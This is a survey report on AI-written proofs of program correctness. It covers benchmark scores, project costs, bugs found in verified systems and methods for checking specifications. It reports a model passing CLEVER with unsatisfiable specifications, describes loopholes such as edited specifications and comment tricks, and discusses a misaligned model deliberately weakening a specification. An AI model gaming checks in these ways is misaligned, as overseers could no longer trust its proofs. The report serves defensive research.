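In Lean, one check catches both added axioms and placeholders, because Lean lists placeholders among the axioms. Serbanuta and colleagues allow only Lean's three standard axioms. Verus has a "no-cheating" setting that rejects its versions of the placeholder, and Xie and colleagues used this setting for every proof.

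In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) prevented models from changing the specification. They also worried that a model could open a comment in one part of the file and close it in another, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model tried this. Ye and colleagues guard against unauthorised edits by taking a fresh copy of the project and pasting in only the sections that the AI is allowed to write.

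People can easily write a precondition that no input satisfies. Suppose someone wants a non-empty list in ascending order without repeats, and requires that a[i] < a[j] for all positions i and j, but forgets to add that i must come before j. When i and j are the same position, the condition requires a number to be smaller than itself, so no list qualifies. Every program then meets the specification, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. Testing the precondition on the list 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake. Xie and colleagues generated an average of 246 valid inputs for each problem, with the correct outputs, which also confirms that some input satisfies each precondition.

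Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found a related fault in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark in which the AI also writes the specification. CLEVER accepts the AI's specification if the AI can prove it equivalent to a reference version. But two specifications that no program can meet are automatically equivalent, and Claude passed the test this way on two tasks. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a sample program that provably meets each specification. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet, and found several mistakes this way while building their benchmark. These checks catch impossible specifications, but people still have to judge whether a possible one describes what they want.

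Lean also lets an author attach separate compiled code to a definition, so the proof may be about one program while the computer runs another. Ye and colleagues look for this with fixed rules and a language model judge. The language model can make mistakes, so this defence is weaker than a mechanical comparison of files.

The faults that Lean's maintainers repaired in July 2026 show why a second, up-to-date checker is worth having. Verus users don't have this protection because, as Serbanuta and colleagues point out, a pass in Verus is a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

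### Scores on program verification

Benchmarks differ in how much the AI has to write. *P³* (2026) reports that *Verina* and CLEVER were designed to cover the specification, the code and the proof. The vericoding benchmark supplies the specification and requires the code and proof, and DafnyBench requires only the proof. Researchers often run just one part of a benchmark, so two scores on the same benchmark may measure different tasks.

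The vericoding benchmark is the largest, with 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Rust (checked with Verus) and Lean. The success rates of 27% to 82% that Tegmark cited in his talk come from its first test, in 2025. For those rates, Bursuc and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model reached about 68% in Dafny, 31% in Rust and 18% in Lean. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

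Results since then include:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the AI wrote | Earlier result | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 in Dafny | Proof | 68% (2024) | 89% (best single model, 2025) |
| Verina | 189 in Lean | Proof | 4.9% (2025) | 100% settled |
| NTP4VC | 600 in Lean | Proof | 3% (early 2026) | 99.5% settled |
| CLEVER | 161 in Lean | Specification, code and proof | 1 task (2025) | 59 tasks |
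| VeriContest | 1,007 in Rust | Proof | 14% (spring 2026) | 100% |
| AEGIS | Sample of 2,000 in Lean, from Rust | Proof | None | 52.7% |
| Vero | 43 software projects in Lean | Code and proof | None | 27 projects |

"Settled" means that the AI proved the statement or proved it false. Some statements are false because benchmarks contain mistakes. On Verina, a system from the company Harmonic proved 160 statements in 2025 and refuted another 23. On NTP4VC, whose tasks come from existing verification projects, EasyProver found 588 proofs and 9 refutations.

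The rise in VeriContest scores overstates how much the models improved, because the test conditions differed. GPT-5.5 scored 14% in Verus with one attempt per problem. Opus 5.5 wrote its proofs in Lean and had up to 40 official checks per theorem, along with other tools and worked examples. It proved all 1,325 theorems at a median cost of $1.20 each. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company makes the verification tool, also tried Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowing up to ten rounds. It proved 49, including 18 at the first attempt. Those reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but no Lean proofs of the theorems existed for it to copy.

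In a smaller comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues kept the tools the same and changed the model. They chose ten theorems and planned to try each model on every theorem at five effort settings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, failed in all 43 of its attempts, and the researchers skipped the other seven because it had already failed on the easier theorems. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight of the ten at the lowest effort setting and all ten at every other setting.

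CLEVER's newest score, by contrast, is misleadingly low. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of these findings. An AI can therefore write a correct specification and fail because it does not match a faulty reference. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 tasks under the official rules. When the researchers instead accepted any specification the AI system judged a reasonable reading of the task, it completed 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. The higher figure relies partly on the AI's own judgement, although the researchers inspected its work.

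AI agents can also write proofs that belong to larger projects when the code already exists. *VeriBase* (2026) describes VeriSoftBench as 500 Lean proof tasks about compilers, programming languages and other software. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of the tasks in a 100-task subset. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents also ported a whole verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

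Writing a whole project and proving all of it is harder. In the Vero tests, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Every agent failed to complete the same ten projects, whether or not it was given the code. One missing invariant can block the proofs of a whole group of specifications, so a high average does not mean a project is nearly finished. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left to prove.

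The agents that succeeded built libraries of lemmas and reused them. These lemmas made up about three-quarters of the lines of proof in completed projects. The other agents passed 84% of the specifications that needed no lemma, but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more. Ye and colleagues allowed 90 minutes per project and tested models that now have successors, so 27 is unlikely to be the limit of what AI can do.

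### What carries over from mathematics

AI has also become very good at proving mathematical theorems. In August 2025, Seed-Prover solved just over half of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university mathematics competition. Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver solved 669 of the benchmark's 672 problems, as well as all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The manuscripts with Lean proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 are further evidence of mathematical ability, but they don't show that AI can verify a program.

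Much of the skill of proving mathematics transfers to proving programs correct. Both require the AI to find useful lemmas, write valid Lean and recover from failed attempts, and the kernel checks both kinds of proof by the same rules. EasyProver used the same general model for the competition problems and the programs. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues suggested that scores in Lean were low because models had mostly learned to prove mathematics. Newer results on Verina and NTP4VC suggest that this focus on mathematics is no longer much of an obstacle for routine program proofs.

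Proofs about realistic code must account for details that competition problems usually lack, such as maximum integer sizes, out-of-range list positions, and loops that change stored data. The AEGIS tasks include all three, and EasyProver proved only 52.7% of the tasks within 30 minutes each. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but 31% of those that set out an explicit contract for the program. Another AI agent wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false, although EasyProver did not refute any.

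Mathematicians also share a large library of definitions and lemmas, which an AI can use to prove a new theorem. A software project often has its own definitions, and the AI has to prove basic facts about them before it can prove anything useful. In the Vero tests, specifications that used one of the project's own helper definitions failed about 15 percentage points more often than others in the same project.

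## What has been verified with AI's help, and at what cost?

In 2025 and 2026, individuals and small teams used AI to finish proofs in days or weeks that would once have taken experts months or years. The software they verified included a small operating-system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic code that Microsoft ships in test versions of Windows. Most of this software was small or newly written, or came with an older proof to imitate. Nearly all the figures for time and money come from the people who did the work.

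### What a proof cost by hand

The seL4 microkernel is the usual yardstick because its developers kept good records. Klein (2009) reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and the proof had 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The proof took about 20 person-years. About nine of these went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. With 220 working days in a year, the effort per line of C was:

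all work on the proof: 20 × 220 / 8,700 ≈ 0.51 person-days

work specific to seL4: 11 × 220 / 8,700 ≈ 0.28 person-days

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it took five to nine times as much work. Klein expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take only six person-years.

The team argued that this was good value. Klein cites a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a demanding security certificate, or $87 million for a kernel of this size. *Proof Statistics*, a page from the same group, Trustworthy Systems, gives the rule as $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. It also says the whole project took 25 person-years, which would have cost $3.75 million at $150,000 per person-year. That is less than either figure, but the rule of thumb is weak evidence because its two versions differ by a factor of ten.

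CompCert, a verified C compiler, took less work than the seL4 microkernel. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards report in *The HACMS program* (2017) that its code and proof came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. They suggest that this is because a compiler's specification is short, since the compiled program only has to behave as the original does, and because a compiler works in separate passes that people can prove individually. The parts of a microkernel depend on one another, and the seL4 team had to prove more than 150 invariants and show that every operation in the kernel preserved them.

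Microsoft Research, Inria and Carnegie Mellon University started Project Everest in 2016 to formally verify the software behind secure web connections. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* credits the project's cryptographic library, HACL*, with showing that such code can be both verified and fast. Firefox and Linux have adopted parts of the library. Everest's researchers worked in F*, a language that passes many proof steps to an SMT solver. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) notes that the solver may not finish, so users have to develop a feel for what it will accept.

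### A drone and a helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a red team of professional hackers attack verified software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which finished in 2017. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The red team had the source code and six weeks for each assessment.

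Before the rebuild, the red team broke into both aircraft easily. It took over the quadcopter in flight. It compromised the helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

The engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the aircraft ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. After this first phase, the red team could not break in by radio.

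In the second phase, the engineers ran camera software on an unverified copy of Linux and used seL4 to separate it from everything critical. They gave the red team administrator rights inside Linux. Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying but could not get out of Linux or disturb the flight.

The last tests on the helicopter simulated an infected USB device and camera software tampered with before delivery. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. DARPA later invited hackers at the DEF CON security conference to try to take over the quadcopter. None succeeded, according to the DARPA manager quoted in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

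The rules excluded hardware attacks and attacks that needed physical access. Jamming could still cut the radio link, and anyone who stole an authorised user's identity could fly the aircraft or crash it. The helicopter was only partly verified. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world. Cofer and colleagues quote the final report, in which the red team called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack".

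The programme did not measure how much of this success came from proof. The engineers had also added authentication, a safer programming language and a new architecture, and some of these would have helped even without proof.

### Why chip makers prove only parts

The HACMS proofs hold only if the hardware is correct. Chip companies use formal verification, partly because they cannot patch a circuit after making it. A division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million in 1994. But engineers usually prove only separate blocks correct, such as the arithmetic unit, and test the rest in simulation.

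One reason is that the number of possible states doubles with every bit of storage, and a whole processor has millions of bits. Another is that a whole chip rarely has one complete specification.

Klein describes a partial proof about the AAMP7, a processor that keeps programs apart in hardware. Researchers proved properties of how information can flow through a detailed model of the design, but people checked by hand that the model matched the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip.

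### Kernels and compilers with AI

The closest AI-assisted counterpart to seL4 is the proof of xv6, a teaching operating system. Two people produced the proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describes the work in unusual detail. They wrote 6,058 prompts. The agents produced about 80 messages for each prompt and ran for 2,153 hours in total, with up to eight sessions at once. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and they also rented cloud machines.

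The subscription price probably understates the cost of the computing. The agents read 174 billion tokens, nearly all of them stored from earlier steps and read again. At an illustrative 50 cents per million, those stored tokens alone would have cost about $86,000. The work also took people's time. If each prompt took a person five minutes, the total was about 500 hours, or a little over a quarter of a person-year.

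Even so, this is far less than the 11 person-years spent on seL4. The comparison is loose, because xv6 is a teaching system of a few thousand lines and its verification began with better tools than the seL4 team had in 2009.

Agents have also been quick when they had an older proof to follow. In the *CompCert4Lean* project, one expert directed many agents at once as they moved CompCert's core from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 proof obligations without adding axioms. The workflow included an audit of the translated definitions and theorems before the agents began most of the proofs, so that they would not spend weeks proving the wrong statements. The earlier team took three person-years, but they had to invent the compiler and the argument for its correctness.

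The port also let agents improve the compiler. GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours each on the Lean version and the original. Its changes cut the running time of compiled test programs by 11.7% with the Lean version and 2.3% with the original, and both versions kept their proof of correctness. The speedup matters because verified software has often been slow. Fisher and colleagues explain that every shortcut that speeds up a program gives people more to prove, so researchers tended to stop at "good enough".

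*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a smaller task, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proved that one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq, preserves the meaning of programs. Claude wrote all 7,800 lines of the proof in about 96 hours, with human guidance. Experts had earlier spent several months on the proof for a closely related pass, and Claude used that proof as a template.

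Agents have needed more human help with new arguments. In a talk, the developers of Lean (2026) described how the researcher Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker stops a program from using references to data in unsafe ways. The work came to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That would be four to five times faster, but nobody did the work without AI for comparison. Claude handled repairs and routine cases. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, including one for reasoning about function calls that took two days.

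AI can still write software faster than it can verify it. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) notes that AI agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux, but nobody had proved it correct.

### Cryptography, messaging and compression

The result closest to everyday use is in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for the library's Rust versions of SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys that should resist quantum computers. The code runs in the Windows builds that Microsoft sends to volunteer testers.

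The proofs show that the code computes what the public standards prescribe. Agents help translate each standard into a Lean specification, which copies the standard's structure so that people can compare the two line by line. The agents then write most of the routine proofs. The theorems also cover versions of the code for different processors, but they rely on short, hand-reviewed descriptions of some special processor instructions.

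Microsoft has published the proofs, so outsiders can recheck them. It also claims that agents have dramatically shortened months of specialist work, but it gives no hours or costs that would let outsiders check this. A Microsoft researcher quoted in the Lean talk went further, saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

Signal, the messaging service, is a larger target. Its developers already use formal analysis. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, describes how his company, Cryspen, worked with them on a new encryption protocol from the first designs to the code. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers announced Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code.

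*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes a workflow in which people write the specifications, agents write the proofs, Lean checks the proofs, and people review them for how easy they are to read and maintain. One group of contributors proves that the protocols are secure in the abstract, another verifies individual functions, and a later stage has to join the two sets of proofs.

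A typical function does arithmetic on numbers too large for one machine word, so it splits each number into five pieces. The theorem is that every piece of the result stays within its limit and that the result equals the input modulo a fixed prime. In April the project was still asking volunteers for specifications and proofs, so it had a plan and some verified parts but had not verified Signal as a whole.

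Compression libraries are an easier target because their main requirement is simple. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, ran the experiment that produced lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. According to clawdbytes' *When AI Writes the Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Claude did the conversion with minimal human guidance and no special training in theorem proving. The Lean talk shows a version of the main theorem that replaces the fixed one-gigabyte limit with a maximum data size that the user chooses.

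ImperialViolet's trial is useful because its author was trying out other people's tools. He wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format, and asked several language models to prove four properties of the function that builds its decoding table. One property was that, for every symbol in use and every possible next state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads to that next state. The models succeeded in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, after changing the code to make it easier to prove. The proof covered only that function, and the whole decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

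### Cloud services and a chip

Verified code already runs in the cloud. AWS has verified Cedar, the engine that decides who may access what in an application. It also uses SampCert, which adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. According to the Lean talk, SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proofs and is over twice as fast as a popular alternative on one task. Neither account credits AI with the proofs, so these cases show that cloud companies will use verified code, but not what AI can prove.

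For chips, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents that proved a theorem from 1990 in a proof checker and designed the corresponding network as a circuit. Within weeks, he submitted the circuit for manufacture on a shared production run. He calls the result an existence proof. It shows that one person can now take a small design from theorem to factory, but it is little evidence of whether the same approach would work for a commercial processor.

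All the effort figures below are the developers' own, and readers can't check them as they can a published proof, by rerunning it.

| Project | What the proof covers | AI's part | Time and money | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | A small kernel's compiled code | Agents, with 6,058 human prompts | 2,153 agent hours, under $3,000 plus cloud machines | Teaching system |
| CompCert4Lean | Core of a C compiler | Many agents under one expert | Six weeks | Research; it produces working Linux programs |
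| CertiCoq | One compiler pass | All the proof writing | 96 hours | Research compiler |
| Move | Borrow checker, 39,000 lines of Lean | Repairs and routine cases | 27 working days | Model of a blockchain language |
| SymCrypt | SHA-3 and ML-KEM | Most routine proofs, help with specifications | Microsoft gives none | Windows test builds |
| Zstandard trial | One function | All the proof, some changes to the code | 20 minutes, part of a $20 subscription | Private experiment |
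| Network chip | A 1990 theorem | A group of agents under one person | Weeks of evenings and weekends | Submitted for manufacture |

### Concurrency

Programs that do several things at once are much harder to verify. Suppose two threads each add one to a counter that stands at 5. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and the counter ends at 6 instead of the correct 7. The steps of two ten-step threads can interleave in 184,756 ways, and those of two twenty-step threads in about 138 billion.

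Separation logic, the method used in the xv6 proof, avoids listing the interleavings. It assigns each piece of memory to one thread at a time, or to a lock. Every lock has an invariant that must be true whenever the lock is free. A thread that takes the lock may break the invariant but must restore it before releasing the lock. People or agents can then prove each thread correct separately. The hard part is deciding which thread or lock owns each piece of memory and what invariant each lock should have.

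Many tools leave out concurrency. CompCert's proof did not cover concurrent programs when Fisher and colleagues described it, and Kraken, a recent Lean model of Intel-type processors, is meant for sequential code. The xv6 result is encouraging because a real kernel, even a small one, has to handle concurrency.

### Code that nobody wrote with proof in mind

Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code. The verifier has to work out the intended properties from old code and documents, and the original programmers made choices that no one would make if they had to prove the code correct. HACMS avoided much of this work by rewriting the critical parts and isolating the rest.

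AI-assisted projects have mostly done the same. The proof of lean-zip covers a new library, so the C version of zlib that people use is no more trustworthy than before. SymCrypt's engineers write ordinary Rust, but they write it from scratch. Rust's rules prevent two parts of a program from unexpectedly changing the same memory, and Microsoft explains that this removes much of the reasoning that makes C laborious to verify. Rust code that opts out of these rules is harder to verify. According to the Lean talk, such code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software, and a Google team is building tools to verify it.

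*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives some idea of the extra computing needed for existing software. Agents had to fix real-world issues and produce machine-checked proofs. With Nagini, a verifier for Python, they read an average of 438,000 tokens per attempt when they did every stage themselves, compared with 200,000 in the unaided baseline.

Older proofs are also hard to combine. Galois counts dozens of incompatible mathematical definitions of what C programs mean. A theorem that uses one definition may be useless to a project that uses another.

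As a program gets longer, the standard methods in the proof software Lean take disproportionately longer to work out what needs proving. Lean's developers built a new framework, SymM, that kept the growth in time proportional on a test with up to 1,000 steps. They said verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow without it.

### Keeping a proof up to date

When a program changes, its proof may stop working. Klein reports what this cost the seL4 team:

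| Change to the kernel | Effort to prove it again |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | Low, in proportion to the change |
| One new system call, which took a day to write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, memory tables and separate address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A new way of replying to messages, under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The last change involved few lines of code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Some invariants turned out to be false, so the team had to change them and prove each new one for every operation. The number of invariants a change affects therefore matters more than its length.

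The xv6 proof is more vulnerable to changes than most because it is about the compiled program. Recompiling the kernel can alter the instructions even for source code that no programmer edited.

Agents should help with proof repair, since much of it is tedious and the checker shows which steps failed. Microsoft already uses them to repair proofs after engineers reorganise code. But Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists proof repair, invariants and long chains of reasoning among the tasks still difficult for current models. ImperialViolet also raises the question of whether agents will keep up with larger systems, where one change to a precise type can require changes to everything built on it.

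### The forecasts so far

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, so developers rationally skip the proofs. If AI made proofs much cheaper, he reasoned, more software would be worth verifying. He also expected people to want proofs in place of human review once AI wrote most of the code.

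Ten months later, he looks right about cost, at least for small and well-defined programs. He expected full automation within a few years, but for now people still choose the strategy, as the thousands of prompts for xv6 show. Verification has not become mainstream. Specialists led nearly all the projects above, and only SymCrypt's AI-assisted proofs cover code that a large company is preparing to release widely.

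Kleppmann thought that culture would soon be the main obstacle, but his own argument suggests that developers' incentives are another. He notes that users, not developers, bear most of the cost of bugs. Making proofs cheaper doesn't give developers any more to gain from preventing them.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made bolder forecasts in June 2026. He thought each of these was more than 80% likely by the end of 2027: proofs of the C compilers clang and gcc, a proof that Linux has no memory errors, and a proof of a whole commercial chip. His caveat was that AI might write part of the specifications. The forecasts could then come true without any person having written, or perhaps fully understood, all of the specifications.

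The compilers look the most plausible of these, since they divide into passes and CompCert offers a model to follow. But clang and gcc are far larger than CompCert, and nobody designed them to be verified. Researchers have proved whole processor designs correct, though a commercial chip has many more parts and its owner would have to cooperate.

Sceptics about verifying Linux point to its size, which is about 40 million lines, or 4,600 times that of the seL4 kernel. At 11 person-years per seL4-sized piece, a proof by hand would take about 50,000 person-years. If agents could verify each piece for what xv6 cost, the total would be between $14 million and $400 million, depending on whether one counts subscriptions or tokens. Large technology companies could afford that. Irving's forecast also requires only the absence of memory errors, a much weaker property than full correctness, and most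 of Linux consists of drivers that any one computer doesn't use.

The estimate assumes that cost grows in proportion to size, but experience with seL4 suggests that it grows faster when a system's parts depend on one another. Linux is also highly concurrent and written mostly in C. An 80% chance by the end of 2027 therefore seems too high for Linux, even at the current rate of progress. Its developers also merge more than 10,000 changes into each release, about every ten weeks. A proof of one frozen version could fulfil the forecast and be out of date within days, unless agents could repair it as fast as people changed the code.

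## Who checks that the specification is right?

People have to check the specification, because it is right only if it describes what they want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls this check the central bottleneck for reliable AI-written software, since only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. Tools can help by finding cases that a specification handles in surprising ways. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will lie in specifications and the assumptions behind them. Bugs found in verified systems are early examples of such mistakes.

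### Where verified systems have failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none in the proved protocols that keep the copies consistent. The bug trackers of four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in one year, but those systems had more features and far more users to notice faults.

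Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the proved program to the network and the disk. One server relied on a single network read returning a whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Three more bugs were in the verification tools. One tool did not detect when the prover crashed, and it then reported any program as correct, even one that asserted something false.

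The last two bugs were in specifications. A network can deliver the same message twice, so one of the systems, IronFleet, ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank that relied on such a program might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. Both groups used the same technical term for the property that had been proved, but the developers defined it more narrowly.

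In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs and found some in every compiler they tested. In CompCert, the verified compiler, six bugs in the unverified front end silently produced wrong code. Two others exposed a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert put −44,432 in that instruction, which had only 16 bits for the number, too few to hold it. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so this mistake did no harm. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong-code bug in its proved optimisation passes.

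The Spectre attacks, which researchers made public in 2018, exploit another gap between processors and the usual models of them. Suppose a program checks that position i lies inside an array before reading the entry there. To save time, the processor may guess that the check will succeed and read ahead. If i is outside the array, the processor discards the result, but it may already have used secret data from that position to choose what to load next into its fast memory. An attacker can then recover the secret by timing later reads. A proof that the program never reads outside the array may be valid and still give no protection against this attack, because the usual model of a processor leaves out these early reads.

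The 2026 test of lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and verified, followed the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the tester removed the theorems so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it. In about 106 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a 156-byte file that triggered a bug in the Lean runtime, on which the library runs. The file listed the size of its data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, which pushed the total past the largest 64-bit number and wrapped it around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes for data that could be much longer. The ordinary unzip program compares the listed size with the actual size, but the library's unverified file parser passed on the listed size without checking it.

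Most of these bugs were in code that nobody had proved correct, so making proofs easier to produce could prevent many of them. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. But easier proofs would not remove bugs that come from wrong assumptions. A proof about the shim layer, for example, needs a specification of the network, and whoever writes it has to know that a read may return only part of a request. If they make the same false assumption as the programmer, the proof will succeed and the server will still crash.

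### When an AI writes the specification too

Fonseca and colleagues explain that the proved parts were so reliable because a proved component can fail only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it. Two people working separately are unlikely to make mistakes that match in this way.

If an AI writes both the code and the specification, the two may well match even when both misread the user's request. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which keeps only the numbers that never repeat. Suppose an AI misreads one request in 20. If someone else wrote the specifications and misread requests just as often but independently, both the code and the specification would be wrong on only one request in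 400. If the AI writes both from the same misreading, both are wrong on one request in 20, and each wrong program can come with a valid proof.

A weak specification is also easier to meet. Developers who reward a model for every accepted proof may therefore teach it to leave out difficult conditions, and a careless model may omit them by accident. For example, an AI might specify an access-control program like this:

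if a user is authorised, the program grants the request.

A program that grants every request satisfies this specification, because it doesn't require the program to refuse everyone else, which is the condition that keeps intruders out. A misaligned model could omit that condition deliberately, and the formula would look the same as if the omission were an honest mistake. The proof checker would accept the proof in both cases.

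Weak specifications are common, at least in research collections. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 small verified programs from two benchmarks for judging AI-generated specifications. It defined a specification as weak if it allowed more than one output for some valid input. By that definition, 3,323 of the specifications (85%) were weak.

One program calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer be zero or more, yet the benchmark had labelled that specification strong. Silva and colleagues' tool replaced the program with one that always returns zero, and the replacement passed verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

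The replacement program and the test input together form a certificate that anyone can recheck. To certify that a specification is strong, the tool has the verifier prove that the specification allows at most one output for each input. These certificates contradicted the benchmarks' own labels for 16% of the programs. In 19 of the 20 disagreements in the hand-labelled benchmark, the reviewers had called the specification strong and the tool showed it was weak.

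The figure of 85% is not an error rate, because a weak specification can be exactly what the user wants. A binary search, for example, may return any position that holds the target. A strong specification can also be wrong, such as a rule that a sorting program must always return the empty list, which allows only one output. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) give a better idea of how often real projects need stronger specifications. They ran a similar tool on 794 real-world Dafny programs and checked some of the results by hand. In that subset they found five specifications that needed strengthening, or about one for every 241 lines of code.

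### Testing a specification

People can test a specification before anyone has written the program. Lahiri recommends checking that it is sound, meaning it accepts correct outputs, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect ones.

Take a program that finds the numbers that two lists have in common. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. GPT-4 wrote this specification for such a program:

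every number in the output is in both lists, and no number appears in the output twice.

The specification accepts 2, 3, so it passes the soundness test. To test completeness, the user alters the output and checks whether the specification rejects it. It rejects 2, 5 because 5 is not in both lists, and 2, 2 because of the repeat. But it accepts 2 alone and the empty list. It also needs to require that every number that is in both lists appears in the output. Expert reviewers had labelled the faulty version strong, and an automatic completeness test found the mistake.

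The result depends on which alterations the tester tries. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a program that picks out the odd numbers from a list. Its specification did not require the numbers to stay in their original order. An earlier method that alters outputs accepted the specification, but a method that uses ordinary test cases rejected it.

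Another approach is to damage the program and check whether verification still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code, then used it to look for the missing requirement in IronFleet. Depending on the function they damaged, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts to find a harmful change that still passed verification. It needed so many attempts because several changes in different parts of the code had to match. Someone hiding a weakness deliberately could make it even harder to find by chance.

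Faster provers also help with a third method, which is to prove something about the specification that should be false. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter. They proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value, which confirmed that the specification allowed the system to carry out one request many times. An AI could try hundreds of such proofs overnight, but a person would still have to decide which results were unacceptable.

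All these tests lose much of their value if the AI that wrote the specification also writes the examples, because it may repeat any misunderstanding in them. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) avoids this by testing AI-written specifications on cases made by people. Some come from the programming-contest site Codeforces, where contestants design inputs that break one another's programs. For most new software, someone would have to create such inputs.

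### Comparing independent specifications

If two authors specify the same program separately, a prover can check whether their specifications agree. Any disagreement shows that at least one author misunderstood the request or that the request was ambiguous. The user can then resolve the disagreement by looking at an input that the two specifications treat differently.

This works only to the extent that the authors make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues relied on the same principle when they compared compilers, and they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. But they cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program shared many errors. Two runs of one language model share all their training, so their mistakes are probably closer to those of two copies of one compiler. Models from different companies may differ more,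 although they learn from much of the same text. The safest comparison is with a specification that a person wrote, but even that may be wrong. About half of the reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were arguably faulty.

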